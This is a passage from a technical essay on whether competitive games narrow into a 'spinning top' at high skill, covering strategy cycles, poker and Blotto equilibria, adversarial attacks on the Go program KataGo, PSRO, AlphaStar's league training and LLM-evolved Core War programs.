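The Random Game of Skill shows that a game can be classified as transitive and still contain many cycles. If we treat its payoffs as log-odds, the largest disc game is transitive and about 20 times as large as the next one, so Bertrand and colleagues' method would classify the whole game as transitive. Yet about 5% of all groups of three strategies form a cycle, compared with 25% in a random tournament. With 1,000 strategies, that makes nearly nine million cycles, most of them among strategies of medium strength.

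Strang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that intransitive tournaments are the norm in real data, while Cebra and Strang wrote in 2024 that real systems are mostly hierarchical. Both claims can be true, because one cycle is enough to make a tournament intransitive, however well a ranking predicts the other results.

The finding that real games are mostly transitive is therefore compatible with the spinning top, which needs a tall axis as well as a wide middle. The objection is stronger when it concerns the winning margins within cycles rather than the number of cycles. If average chess players form cycles in which each beats the next 51% of the time, a rating will still predict their games well, even though three-cycle counts treat a 51% win rate the same as a 100% one. Bertrand and colleagues sampled strong players, so their data don't show how large the margins are among average players.

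## Whether cycles disappear among the strongest players

Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to become rare as players approach perfect play. Theory supports this for perfect players of games without hidden information, but not for games like poker. The most direct test with real players comes from Go, where a program that beginners can beat has defeated programs far stronger than any professional.

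### When both players see everything

Go, chess and Tic-Tac-Toe are turn-based games with no hidden information or chance, so in principle we can work backwards from the final positions and label every position as a win, draw or loss with best play. A player who always keeps the best available label plays perfectly without randomness. This player never loses a two-game match with sides swapped, so no cycle can include them, and the width at the very top is zero when measured by cycles.

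Cluster size is a less reliable guide, because a game can have a perfect pure strategy, so that nobody needs to mix, and still have a large top cluster. If we add a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors that draws with everything, that option is a perfect pure strategy. But the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors is just as safe, so the entropy rule puts all four options in the top cluster.

The argument also applies only to perfect players. The earlier example of players who resign on purpose showed that any Go strategy some opponent can beat belongs to a cycle.

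### When players have something to hide

In games with hidden information, a perfect player usually has to be unpredictable. Kuhn poker shows why. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip.

Suppose the first player has the queen and passes, and the second player bets. The second player always bets with the king, which can't lose, and bluffs with the jack with probability *b*. Folding costs the first player one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for an average of

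2(*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*).

The first player should always fold if the second player never bluffs, and always call if the second player always bluffs, since calling then averages zero. The two choices are equally good when *b* = 1/3, so the second player should bluff with the jack a third of the time. A similar calculation shows that the first player should sometimes call with the queen and sometimes fold. Any deterministic player therefore has a weakness that an opponent can exploit.

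Czarnecki and colleagues report that the clusters in Kuhn poker grow towards the top. Each player can face six situations with two choices in each, so each seat has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. A player who may sit in either seat needs a strategy for both, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations. The published formula seems to pair each first-seat strategy only with the second-seat strategy of the same number. If so, the table covers only 64 of the 4,096 combinations, and its shape depends partly on how the computer numbered the strategies.

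Blotto has the same pattern, for a simpler reason. Each player secretly divides 10 units among 5 fields and wins every field where they have more units than the opponent. The score is the number of fields won minus the number lost. There are 1,001 ways to divide the units, and the fields are interchangeable. Because the maximum-entropy equilibrium is unique, it must give all rearrangements of a division the same probability, so every cluster contains all rearrangements of each of its members. The bottom cluster consists of the five divisions that put all 10 units on one field, which can never win overall. A division such as 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 has 120 arrangements, so its cluster has at least 120 members.

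A Blotto player needs to mix over symmetric arrangements because an opponent who knows the arrangement can beat it. A square Go board also has symmetries, but a Go player doesn't need to mix over them, because knowing the board's orientation doesn't help the opponent.

Czarnecki and colleagues reply that Blotto and Kuhn poker exist for studying game theory, not for enjoyment, that humans find it difficult to mix evenly over all arrangements, and that real games are almost always sequential. But poker is sequential, people play it for enjoyment, and the reasons for bluffing in Kuhn poker don't depend on its three-card deck. The 2020 paper also includes no-limit Texas hold 'em in its list of real-world games. Stratego, in which players hide the ranks of their pieces, is also sequential and popular, and a player who always used the same starting arrangement would soon become predictable.

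So the reply excludes Blotto but doesn't address hidden information. Czarnecki and colleagues didn't measure clusters in full poker or Stratego. The theory shows only that the best play in these games usually needs more than one pure strategy, not that the games are widest at the top.

A single program that randomises correctly can be one that no opponent beats on average. A table that lists each program as one strategy, as the table of AlphaStar agents does, could therefore show a narrow top even in a game where perfect play requires randomising.

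### An attack on KataGo

Nobody knows how to play perfect Go on a full-sized board. The strongest players are programs such as KataGo, which is open-source and learned by self-play. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. Go programmers measure the size of the search in visits per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

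The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics chip), or 0.13% of KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

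Their second attacker, trained against the repaired program, exploits a deeper weakness. It builds a small group that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. Then it slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before the capture, although a human player would easily see the danger. Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack because of the ring. This section calls it a ring attack to avoid confusion with cycles of strategies.

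Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, the ring attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It also won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo didn't find the right move in any of the five lost positions that Wang and colleagues tested, even with a billion visits.

Yet the ring attacker is bad at Go. On a public server it played over 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. One of the researchers, a Go novice, also beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The results form a cycle of three:

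- the attacker beats KataGo;
- KataGo beats strong humans, and therefore ordinary amateurs as well;
- ordinary amateurs beat the attacker.

The one weak point in the last step is that the attacker predicted its human opponents' moves as if those opponents were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would help the attacker much, because it also does poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

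Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network. A human expert on the team learned the attack from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

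### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. According to an estimate in a 2023 comment on *Go has been un-solved*, such positions were much rarer before this change, too rare for the network to learn a general method for judging them.

This defence worked well against the original ring attacker, which lost all 50 test games against the May 2023 network with 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

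*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The other was a new program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network judging the board too locally. The new program played at the level of top humans with enough search.

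| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, "gift" attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
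| KataGo May 2024, trained on rings | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues originally estimated that training the first ring attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues put the figure at 10%, using a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The amount matters because an attacker trained with as much compute as KataGo could win half its games by being equally good.

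The 467% for the vision transformer looks very different because that program had only 563 GPU-days of training, and most of the attacker's compute came from the original attack. Adapting the original attacker took fewer GPU-days than training the program.

The "gift" attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture.

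More search helped the defenders. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost 81% of games to one attacker at 512 visits but only 4% to the same attacker at 4,096. Both sides also improved over the course of training. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker, and new attackers usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo. If training had only produced a cycle, some old attacks would have started working again.

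But hardening the network made it weaker in ordinary play. It loses 66% of games to the original 2022 network when both use 4,096 visits. This creates another cycle, in which the hardened network beats the original ring attacker, the attacker beats the original network, and the original network beats the hardened one. Both networks are among the strongest Go players in the world.

A design that combines the two types of network may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that such a design reduced the average probability of falling for the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But this test used the existing attacker, and KataGo's training against the ring attack had also worked well until somebody trained a new attacker.

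In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that patching individual attacks is hard because the number of possible ring fights is enormous, and an attacker gains little by searching for others once it finds one that works. Differences between the attacks therefore show which weakness each attacker happened to find first, but provide little evidence of how many remain.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their results don't show how well KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks would withstand attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) discusses the KataGo attack and presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a program fails, without training an attacker. A faster search of this kind could reduce the computation needed to test new programs, but to complete a cycle it would have to find a winning line of play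 from the normal start of the game.

Recent evidence also shows how far KataGo still is from perfect play. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new version of the program's analysis of 9x9 openings. Most of the lines rated as draws stayed the same, but some other evaluations changed considerably from the 2024 version.

### Is the attacker near the top or the bottom?

The ring attacker's average results against people place it well down the spinning top. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore argue that KataGo loses to a weak specialist, and that cycles between players of similar strength may still disappear near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues warned in 2020 that reinforcement learning might find very weak strategies that happen to beat a given opponent, and AlphaStar's exploiter agents were already an example.

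With Nash clusters, the answer is different and depends on which players are in the table. If the table has only KataGo, the attacker and an amateur, the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle and share the top cluster. If we add a professional, who beats both the amateur and the attacker, the professional replaces the amateur in that cluster. If we then add the hardened network, it replaces the professional. The attacker stays in the top cluster each time, despite its beginner's rank. But a network that beat all of them would form the top cluster alone, and the attacker would drop out until somebody trained a version that beat the new network.

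Counting three-cycles makes the top look narrower. Suppose 10,000 people lose to KataGo and beat the attacker. This one attacker then puts KataGo in 10,000 three-cycles, but a strategy with as many losses as wins in a group of that size could be in about 25 million. The hypothesis predicts few cycles at the top rather than none, so a handful of attackers wouldn't refute it.

The human expert who knows the ring attack is harder to dismiss than a weak specialist, because the expert also plays well without it. A professional who beats this expert in a normal game but loses to KataGo would complete a cycle that includes no beginners. Nobody seems to doubt that such professionals exist, but Wang and colleagues didn't arrange the match.

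A better defence of the narrow top is that KataGo isn't close to it, even though it is the best player by average results. An opponent that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits has an average payoff of about 0.95. KataGo's exploitability is at least that high, which makes it one of the most exploitable players, almost as bad as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

This defence saves the claim about nearly perfect play but makes it less useful. When Czarnecki and colleagues compared the training methods of well-known systems, they assumed that each project had produced roughly the best agents possible. The results in Go show that being far better than humans isn't enough to justify this assumption. And if we explain every cycle among top programs by saying that they aren't good enough yet, no match between existing programs can be evidence against the hypothesis.

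### Human wins against OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a system for playing the team video game Dota 2, also had weaknesses that human players learned to exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues mention these exploits as a risk of training by reinforcement learning, but they don't describe them or say how often they worked.

A team that beat OpenAI Five would complete a cycle only if it had also lost to a team that OpenAI Five beat. Even then, the result would be less surprising than the one in Go. Dota 2 players act at the same time and can't see everything their opponents do, so predictable play can be a weakness even for highly skilled players.

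### Evidence that could decide the question

The most useful test in Go would be to attack a series of increasingly strong programs, none trained on known attacks, using the same computing budget for each. If the top is narrow and programs are getting closer to it, the attackers should win less often as the programs get stronger. KataGo's published results don't provide this test, because its later networks differ from the 2022 one both in strength and in their training on rings.

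In one early result, though, KataGo became easier for one attacker to beat as it became stronger. Wang and colleagues found that the ring attacker did much worse against an early KataGo network than against the latest one. The early network seemed no better at recognizing the danger, but it made more unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do.

A second test would require every member of a cycle to be good at Go. Researchers could reward an attacker both for beating KataGo and for winning normal games against a wide range of other players. If the attacker reached professional strength and still beat KataGo reliably, the cycle could not be dismissed on the grounds that the attacker is weak on average. If attackers always had to sacrifice one of these abilities to gain the other, the claim that strong all-round players rarely form cycles would have much better support.

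In small games that computers can solve completely, researchers could sort strategies by how much they lose to a perfect opponent and how much they lose to whichever opponent beats them by the most, then check whether cycles become rarer as both losses approach zero. Poker needs a separate test, with one table of results between programs that randomise and another between the pure strategies they use. If only the second table had many cycles among its strongest strategies, hidden information would make perfect players unpredictable without making them beat one another in cycles.

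## The case that training needs a population of opponents

In the original five-strategy game, Top beats every other strategy, Bottom loses to them all, and Rock, Paper and Scissors form a cycle in the middle. Suppose an agent starts as Bottom, and its oracle always returns the weakest strategy that beats the current one. The three middle strategies are equally strong, so the oracle could return any of them first; say it returns Rock. The agent then goes from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock forever. The oracle never returns Top, because a weaker strategy always beats the current one.

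If the agent must instead beat its last two opponents, it escapes the cycle. Rock follows Bottom, and Paper is the weakest strategy that beats both. The agent must then beat Rock and Paper. Scissors loses to Rock, and neither Rock nor Paper can beat itself, so only Top is left.

The weakest-strategy oracle is a worst case. An oracle that chose at random between Paper and Top would leave the cycle after two attempts on average. But if the middle had a million strategies and still only one Top, an oracle choosing at random could take a very long time to find it. The argument for a population therefore depends on real improvements being much harder to find than strategies that merely beat the last opponent.

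### Covering a layer

Proposition 3 of the 2020 paper extends the example to layered Games of Skill. The population has a fixed size, and each step adds a strategy that beats every member and drops an old member. Czarnecki and colleagues show that once some member is above the widest layer, this process converges if the population is at least as large as the best layer any member has reached. If all the members are below the widest layer, the population has to be at least as large as that layer.

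The proof follows the best layer in the population, which we can call *L*.

- A new strategy must beat the members from *L*, so it can't come from a lower layer. It comes from a better layer, which is progress, or from *L* again.
- A newcomer from *L* beats all the members of *L* that are already there, so it is never a repeat. If such newcomers keep coming, the population soon contains the whole of *L*.
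- No strategy in *L* beats the whole of *L*, because it would have to beat itself. The next newcomer must therefore come from a better layer.

Above the widest layer, the layers never get larger, so a population that can cover one of them can cover all the later ones.

The published version lets the learner drop any member, so the learner can cycle forever even with the three members that the proposition requires. Suppose we add a sixth strategy, Basement, that loses even to Bottom, and start with Basement, Bottom and Rock. Paper beats all three and can replace Rock. Scissors then beats all three current members and can replace Paper, Rock can replace Scissors in the same way, and the cycle repeats. Always dropping the oldest member prevents this.

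The proposition sets the population at three opponents for the five-strategy game, but two were enough. The gap can be larger. We can see this by adding a Top that beats every other strategy to each of the two seven-strategy circles from the section on measurement. In the first game, each strategy beats the next three. A population of three can go round the circle forever, since each newcomer beats the three that joined before it, but a fourth opponent forces the agent out of the circle because no strategy in it beats more than three others. In the second game, each strategy beats the first, second and fourth after it, and three opponents are enough. Both circles have seven strategies and 14 cycles of three, so neither number determines how large a population has to be.

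Much smaller populations could be enough in large layers. If coin flips decided the results within a layer of 1,000 strategies, each opponent would rule out about half of the remaining candidates. With 20 opponents, the expected number of strategies in the layer that beat them all would be about 0.001.

The guarantee is of little practical use. Czarnecki and colleagues admit that there is no simple way to find the size of the widest layer without going through the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could compute perfect play directly. For Go, their Theorem 1 implies a layer of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, far more than anyone could store. They offer the guarantee as an intuition for why training with a limited memory often works. The coin-flip layer suggests instead that a few varied opponents can block nearly all the sideways moves without covering the layer.

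### Covering a Nash cluster

Similarly, by Theorem 3, if the population contains a whole Nash cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a better cluster.

To see why, suppose the new strategy belonged to a worse cluster. A player limited to that cluster could beat everything in the covered cluster by always playing the new strategy. The covered cluster would then have a negative relative population performance against the worse cluster, which Theorem 2 rules out. The new strategy can't belong to the covered cluster either, since it would have to beat itself.

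The theorem guarantees progress for only one step at a time. In the changed version of the five-strategy game, where Scissors beats Top, the clusters are {Top, Rock, Scissors}, {Paper} and {Bottom}. A population containing only Paper covers a whole cluster. Top beats Paper, so the agent moves to the first cluster, as the theorem guarantees. Scissors then beats Top, and Rock beats Scissors, but the weakest strategy that beats Rock is Paper, so the agent returns to Paper. Czarnecki and colleagues expect clusters to shrink towards the top, which would make each cluster easier to cover than the one before. In this game the first cluster is the largest, and a one-member population, though enough to cover {Paper}, is too small to cover it.

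There may also be no strategy that beats every member of the population. For example, a game could contain an upper and a lower cycle of rock-paper-scissors, where each upper strategy beats two of the lower ones and loses to the third. The upper three form the better cluster, but if the population contains all three lower strategies, every upper strategy loses to one of them, so the oracle finds nothing and training stops.

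Any of the upper strategies would still win two of its three match-ups, so an oracle that only had to beat the population on average would make progress here. Reinforcement learning usually optimizes average results, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition, but it can sometimes succeed where the condition is impossible to meet.

### Does skill always rise in random games?

Theorem 4 is about the Random Game of Skill, where the payoff is the difference between two strategies' skills plus a random match-up term. The oracle picks a random strategy from those that beat every member of the population, and this strategy replaces a random member. According to the theorem, the population's expected average skill always rises.

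A simple case contradicts this. Let skills and the random terms *W* have variance 1, as in the 2020 simulation, and let the only opponent have skill 3. A strategy with skill *S* beats this opponent if *S* plus the match-up term is greater than 3. The match-up term, ½(*Wᵢⱼ* − *Wⱼᵢ*), has variance ½, so the sum has variance 1.5. Among the strategies that pass the threshold, the average skill is

(1/√1.5) × φ(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)), with *z* = 3/√1.5 ≈ 2.45,

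where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ is the area to its left. The result is about 2.27, so the average newcomer is weaker than the opponent it replaces. It makes up the difference through match-up luck, which averages about 1.13 among the winners.

The proof wrongly assumes that this luck averages zero. It does across all strategies, but not across those that the oracle has selected for winning. Skill rises at first, when the opponents are weak. With one opponent, the break-even point is a skill of about 1.3, which about a tenth of all strategies exceed. In self-play with this oracle, skill would therefore tend to hover around that level.

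Adding opponents of the same skill raises the average because nobody is likely to be lucky against all of them:

| Opponents, all with skill 3 | Average skill of the newcomer | Strategies that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | about 1 in 140 |
| 2 | 2.84 | about 1 in 640 |
| 3 | 3.13 | about 1 in 1,500 |

It takes three opponents for the average newcomer to be an improvement. But a game with 1,000 strategies would often have no such newcomer, so a larger population makes each success more reliable and harder to find.

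Czarnecki and colleagues explain the benefit of a large population differently. They say the random part of the change in average skill has variance σ²/*m*⁴, where *m* is the population size and σ² is the larger of the variances of *S* and *W*. This also looks like a mistake, because only one member changes at each step. The match-up term is therefore divided by *m* only once, and its variance before selection is σ_W²/(2*m*²), where σ_W² is the variance of *W*. With ten members and variance 1, that is 0.005, 50 times the published figure. Dividing by *m* also slows progress, because a good newcomer moves the average of a large population only slightly. The real benefit comes from selection, since a strategy that beats several opponents probably wins because of skill.

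### The 2020 learning curves

Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning on the payoff tables from their nine games. They used nearly the same procedure as the chess study, which needed a population of 50. Each step replaces the oldest of the population's *k* strategies with the weakest strategy that beats them on average. They chose the weakest winner, a pessimistic oracle, because their samples contained too many strong strategies, which would otherwise have made progress look too easy.

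Small populations ended in cycles. As the population size *k* grew, the cycles occurred at higher levels of strength. Above some critical size, the process reached the strongest strategy in almost all the experiments.

A population of one is enough for training in the Elo game, but no population size is enough in the disc game. Under the disc formula, a strategy's total payoff against several points equals its payoff against their sum, so a population of any size acts like a single opponent. Unless the points balance exactly around the centre, half of the disc still beats them on average, so the search continues.

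The curves show results under the average rule, which is weaker than the condition in Proposition 3 or Theorem 3. Under this rule, a population of two can cycle forever in the five-strategy game. If the population is Rock and Paper, Paper beats Rock and draws with itself, so a second copy of Paper can replace Rock. Scissors then beats both copies, and the cycle continues. The published description doesn't specify whether the experiments allowed copies.

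As in the chess study, the oracle only looks up its answer in a table, so the critical sizes depend on the sample and don't indicate how many opponents a neural network would need.

### Policy-space response oracles

The best-known general method for training with a population is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. It repeats four steps:

1. Play the strategies in the population against one another and record the results in a payoff table.
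2. Compute a mixture of these strategies from the table, for example a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new strategy against opponents drawn from the mixture.
4. Add the new strategy to the population.

PSRO with the weakest-strategy oracle starts from Bottom and adds Rock, then Paper, then Scissors. The equilibrium of this population plays the three middle strategies equally often. None of them beats that mixture, so the next strategy added has to be Top.

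If each added strategy gains against the current population's equilibrium, the process can't cycle, because no strategy already in the population can do this. Balduzzi and colleagues prove a geometric version of this result. A finite game has a limited number of strategies, so the process must end. When no strategy in the game gains against the equilibrium mixture, that mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game.

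This argument works for every finite symmetric zero-sum game, so the general case for a population doesn't depend on the spinning-top shape. The shape matters for the more practical question of whether training can also succeed with a small population that discards old opponents.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared these methods in Blotto and in differentiable Lotto, a continuous relative of Blotto, giving each method the same number of oracle calls. The final agent from self-play did worst in both games. Training against the population's equilibrium worked about as well as training against all its members equally. But when they kept every agent from self-play and treated them as a population, this population slightly outperformed both other methods in Blotto, though it still came last in Lotto. In Blotto, then, much of self-play's disadvantage came from discarding the earlier agents at the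 end rather than from the choice of training opponents.

PSRO takes a lot of computation because it needs results for every combination of strategies. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-player game in which each player has ten strategies and each combination needs 1,000 games. Testing the new combinations after one step takes about 3.4 million games, while training the new strategy takes only around 10,000. With two players, the number of games grows more slowly, but it still rises with every strategy added.

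Liu and colleagues instead keep a fixed number of opponents and estimate the payoff table from the learner's training games, without playing extra ones. These estimates are rough because the learner changes during training. When the population is full, the method sorts it into Nash clusters and removes the weakest member of the worst cluster. Removing the strategy with the lowest average payoff could be a mistake, because it might be the only one that counters a dominant opponent. They report that their method produces much less exploitable results than earlier methods that avoid extra games.

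The NeurIPS decision on the paper by Czarnecki and colleagues expressed regret that they hadn't developed one of their ideas far enough to show that it was useful. Liu and colleagues' method puts Nash clustering to practical use, although its way of choosing opponents would also work in games without the spinning-top shape.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's league had three kinds of agent, which differed mainly in how their opponents were selected. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes 12 agents that trained at the same time, with frozen copies of them added to the league during training.

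| Agent | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past opponents it can no longer beat or that exploited main agents (15%) | Beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3 | The current main agents, or their earlier versions if the current ones are too strong | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

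Each time main exploiters add a copy to the league, they reset to their starting point, a network that imitates human players. League exploiters reset a quarter of the time, and main agents never do. DeepMind (2019) explained that an exploiter's job is to expose flaws so that the main agent can grow stronger, so it doesn't matter if the exploiter loses to everyone else.

When main agents play past opponents, they meet the difficult ones most often. Each opponent is sampled with weight (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the agent's chance of beating it and *p* is a positive number. With *p* = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and one that it always beats never comes up. This shifts training towards beating every member of the league, as Proposition 3 and Theorem 3 require, rather than beating the league on average. If all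 opponents came up equally often, an agent could ignore a rare exploit and still have a good average.

DeepMind tested these choices in a simplified version of the project, with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. Under the standard Elo formula, a 284-point lead implies winning about 84% of games against the main agents trained alone.

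The whole league's relative population performance, which the paper uses to measure exploitability, rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Part of this increase may have come from having more strategies, since adding strategies can never lower a population's score on this measure. The main agents' ratings don't have this problem, but if the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent separately, the larger leagues also used more computation.

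Another test varied only the opponents of the main agents:

| Opponents | Elo | Win rate against the most difficult past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past players, difficult ones more often | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half self-play, half difficult past players | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play alone was far stronger than training against past players alone, and only 21 points below the mixture, which would win about 53% of games between the two. This suggests that the stored opponents added little overall strength and mainly stopped agents from forgetting how to beat earlier versions. The larger gains in strength came from adding exploiters, which expose new weaknesses instead of repeating old opponents.

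In the full league, the equilibrium of all players put most of its weight on recent ones. For example, one player created on day 20 joined the equilibrium immediately and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it. The main exploiters also became less successful over time. Both results suggest that the league was making progress rather than cycling. Neither result rules out weaknesses that no exploiter found. The online games against people didn't test for such weaknesses, because AlphaStar played anonymously and opponents couldn't study it over repeated matches.

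A league also needs enough computation to produce varied opponents. *TStarBot-X* (2020) followed AlphaStar's set-up, but generated data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and trained on it at 1/30. The agents kept getting stronger, but the league's strategies still varied little after five days. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a specific goal, and reports that these exploiters find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's do.

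### Starting higher up the spinning top

If the spinning top narrows towards its upper end, an agent that starts near that end should need fewer opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search, imitation of human players and well-chosen network designs help by giving the agent a stronger start and ruling out many weak strategies, which leaves fewer cycles to get past. Their Tic-Tac-Toe calculation is consistent with this, since the guaranteed cycle length fell when players searched deeper or had to begin with a particular move.

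"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" illustrates the claim that systems with stronger starting points need simpler methods of choosing opponents. Its diagram shows which part of the spinning top each of several well-known systems had to explore. But the paper worked out these ranges from how complicated each system's method was, assuming that the spinning-top hypothesis is true, so the diagram can't be evidence for the claim.

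AlphaStar's results show that human data mattered greatly. In the simplified project, an agent trained without it reached an Elo rating of only 149, below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent at 418. An agent that only imitated humans reached 936. Training that agent further with reinforcement learning raised its rating to 1020, and adding a penalty for moving too far from human play raised it to 1400. Rewarding the agent for following build orders and other features of sampled human games raised it to 1540.

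Before any reinforcement learning, the full system ranked above 84% of human players. But in the simplified project, exploiters still added 284 points when the agents already had all the human data, so these numbers don't show that prior knowledge can replace a population. Human games also gave the agents a variety of strategies to try, which may have made the population more useful instead of less necessary.

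To measure the trade-off, researchers would have to vary both an agent's starting strength and the number of opponents it trains against. AlphaStar's published tests vary only one of the two at a time. If Czarnecki and colleagues are right, adding opponents should help agents that start weak much more than agents that start strong.

### Cycles in programs written by a language model

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of stored opponents and measured cycling directly. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors.

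In each round, the search looks for a warrior that does well in a battle against the champions of earlier rounds. It keeps a varied archive of candidates, has the language model change one, and stores the result if it is better than the archived warrior of the same type. Kumar and colleagues ran this search from 96 different starting warriors and varied how many recent champions each new warrior had to face.

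When the search used ten past champions as opponents instead of one, the number of three-cycles among the champions fell by 77%. The argument for populations implies such a drop, but it is partly built into the method. If every champion beat all earlier ones, no cycle could exist, so rewarding wins against earlier champions should reduce cycles in almost any game. The reduction therefore shows that the search largely achieved its aim, but not that stronger Core War programs have fewer cycles among them.

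Progress also didn't require a long history of opponents. Kumar and colleagues tested each warrior against 317 programs written by people and recorded the share it beat or tied. This share rose over the rounds whether the search used one past champion or more as opponents. An agent can therefore become stronger against outsiders while some of its versions still beat one another in cycles. However, the runs with one opponent still had some memory, because every round began with all the earlier champions in the archive as material for new programs.

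Training against a single fixed opponent worked much less well. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%.

Warriors from different starting points also became more alike in their results against the human programs, though not in their code. This fits a spinning top that narrows as strategies improve, but it is weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues could detect the trend only by combining many runs, and results against a fixed set of opponents have to become more alike as warriors get closer to beating all of them.

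Language models can also act as the oracle in PSRO. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which Bachrach and colleagues used them this way to produce programs that play checkers. The model's knowledge of the game provides the strong start in such a system and PSRO provides the opponents, so varying the two separately would be one way to test the trade-off Czarnecki and colleagues proposed.

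## Whether more diversity makes a population harder to beat

A population needs different strategies to keep a learner from cycling among strategies at the same skill level. Ten copies of Rock do this no better than one. Several groups have therefore modified PSRO to reward the oracle for producing strategies unlike those already in the population. They measure difference in several ways, but all of these measures can rise without the population becoming harder to beat.

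### The gamescape

Most of the bonuses look at results. Each strategy has a row in the payoff table with its results against the stored opponents, and a player who mixes strategies gets the matching mixture of rows. Balduzzi and colleagues call the set of all rows that a population can produce this way its gamescape:

{Σ *αᵢ***m**ᵢ, with every *αᵢ* ≥ 0 and Σ *αᵢ* = 1},

where **m**ᵢ is the row of strategy *i*. For rock-paper-scissors, the rows (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0) are the corners of a triangle, and the gamescape is the whole triangle. A second copy of Scissors doesn't change it. If every payoff is a difference between ratings, the gamescape is a straight line, however many strategies there are.

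If one population's gamescape contains another's, the first population does at least as well against any opponents, provided that the payoff rows include results against every possible opponent. In practice the rows include results against only the stored opponents, and the main criticism of these diversity bonuses is based on that limitation.

### Training on strengths

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a score called effective diversity:

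*d* = Σ *pᵢpⱼ* max(*aᵢⱼ*, 0),

where *aᵢⱼ* is the payoff to strategy *i* against strategy *j* and **p** is the population's equilibrium. It adds up how much the strategies in the equilibrium's support win from one another. In rock-paper-scissors, three of the nine pairings are wins, so *d* = 1/3. The equilibrium weights are there to avoid rewarding agents that "lose in new and surprising ways".

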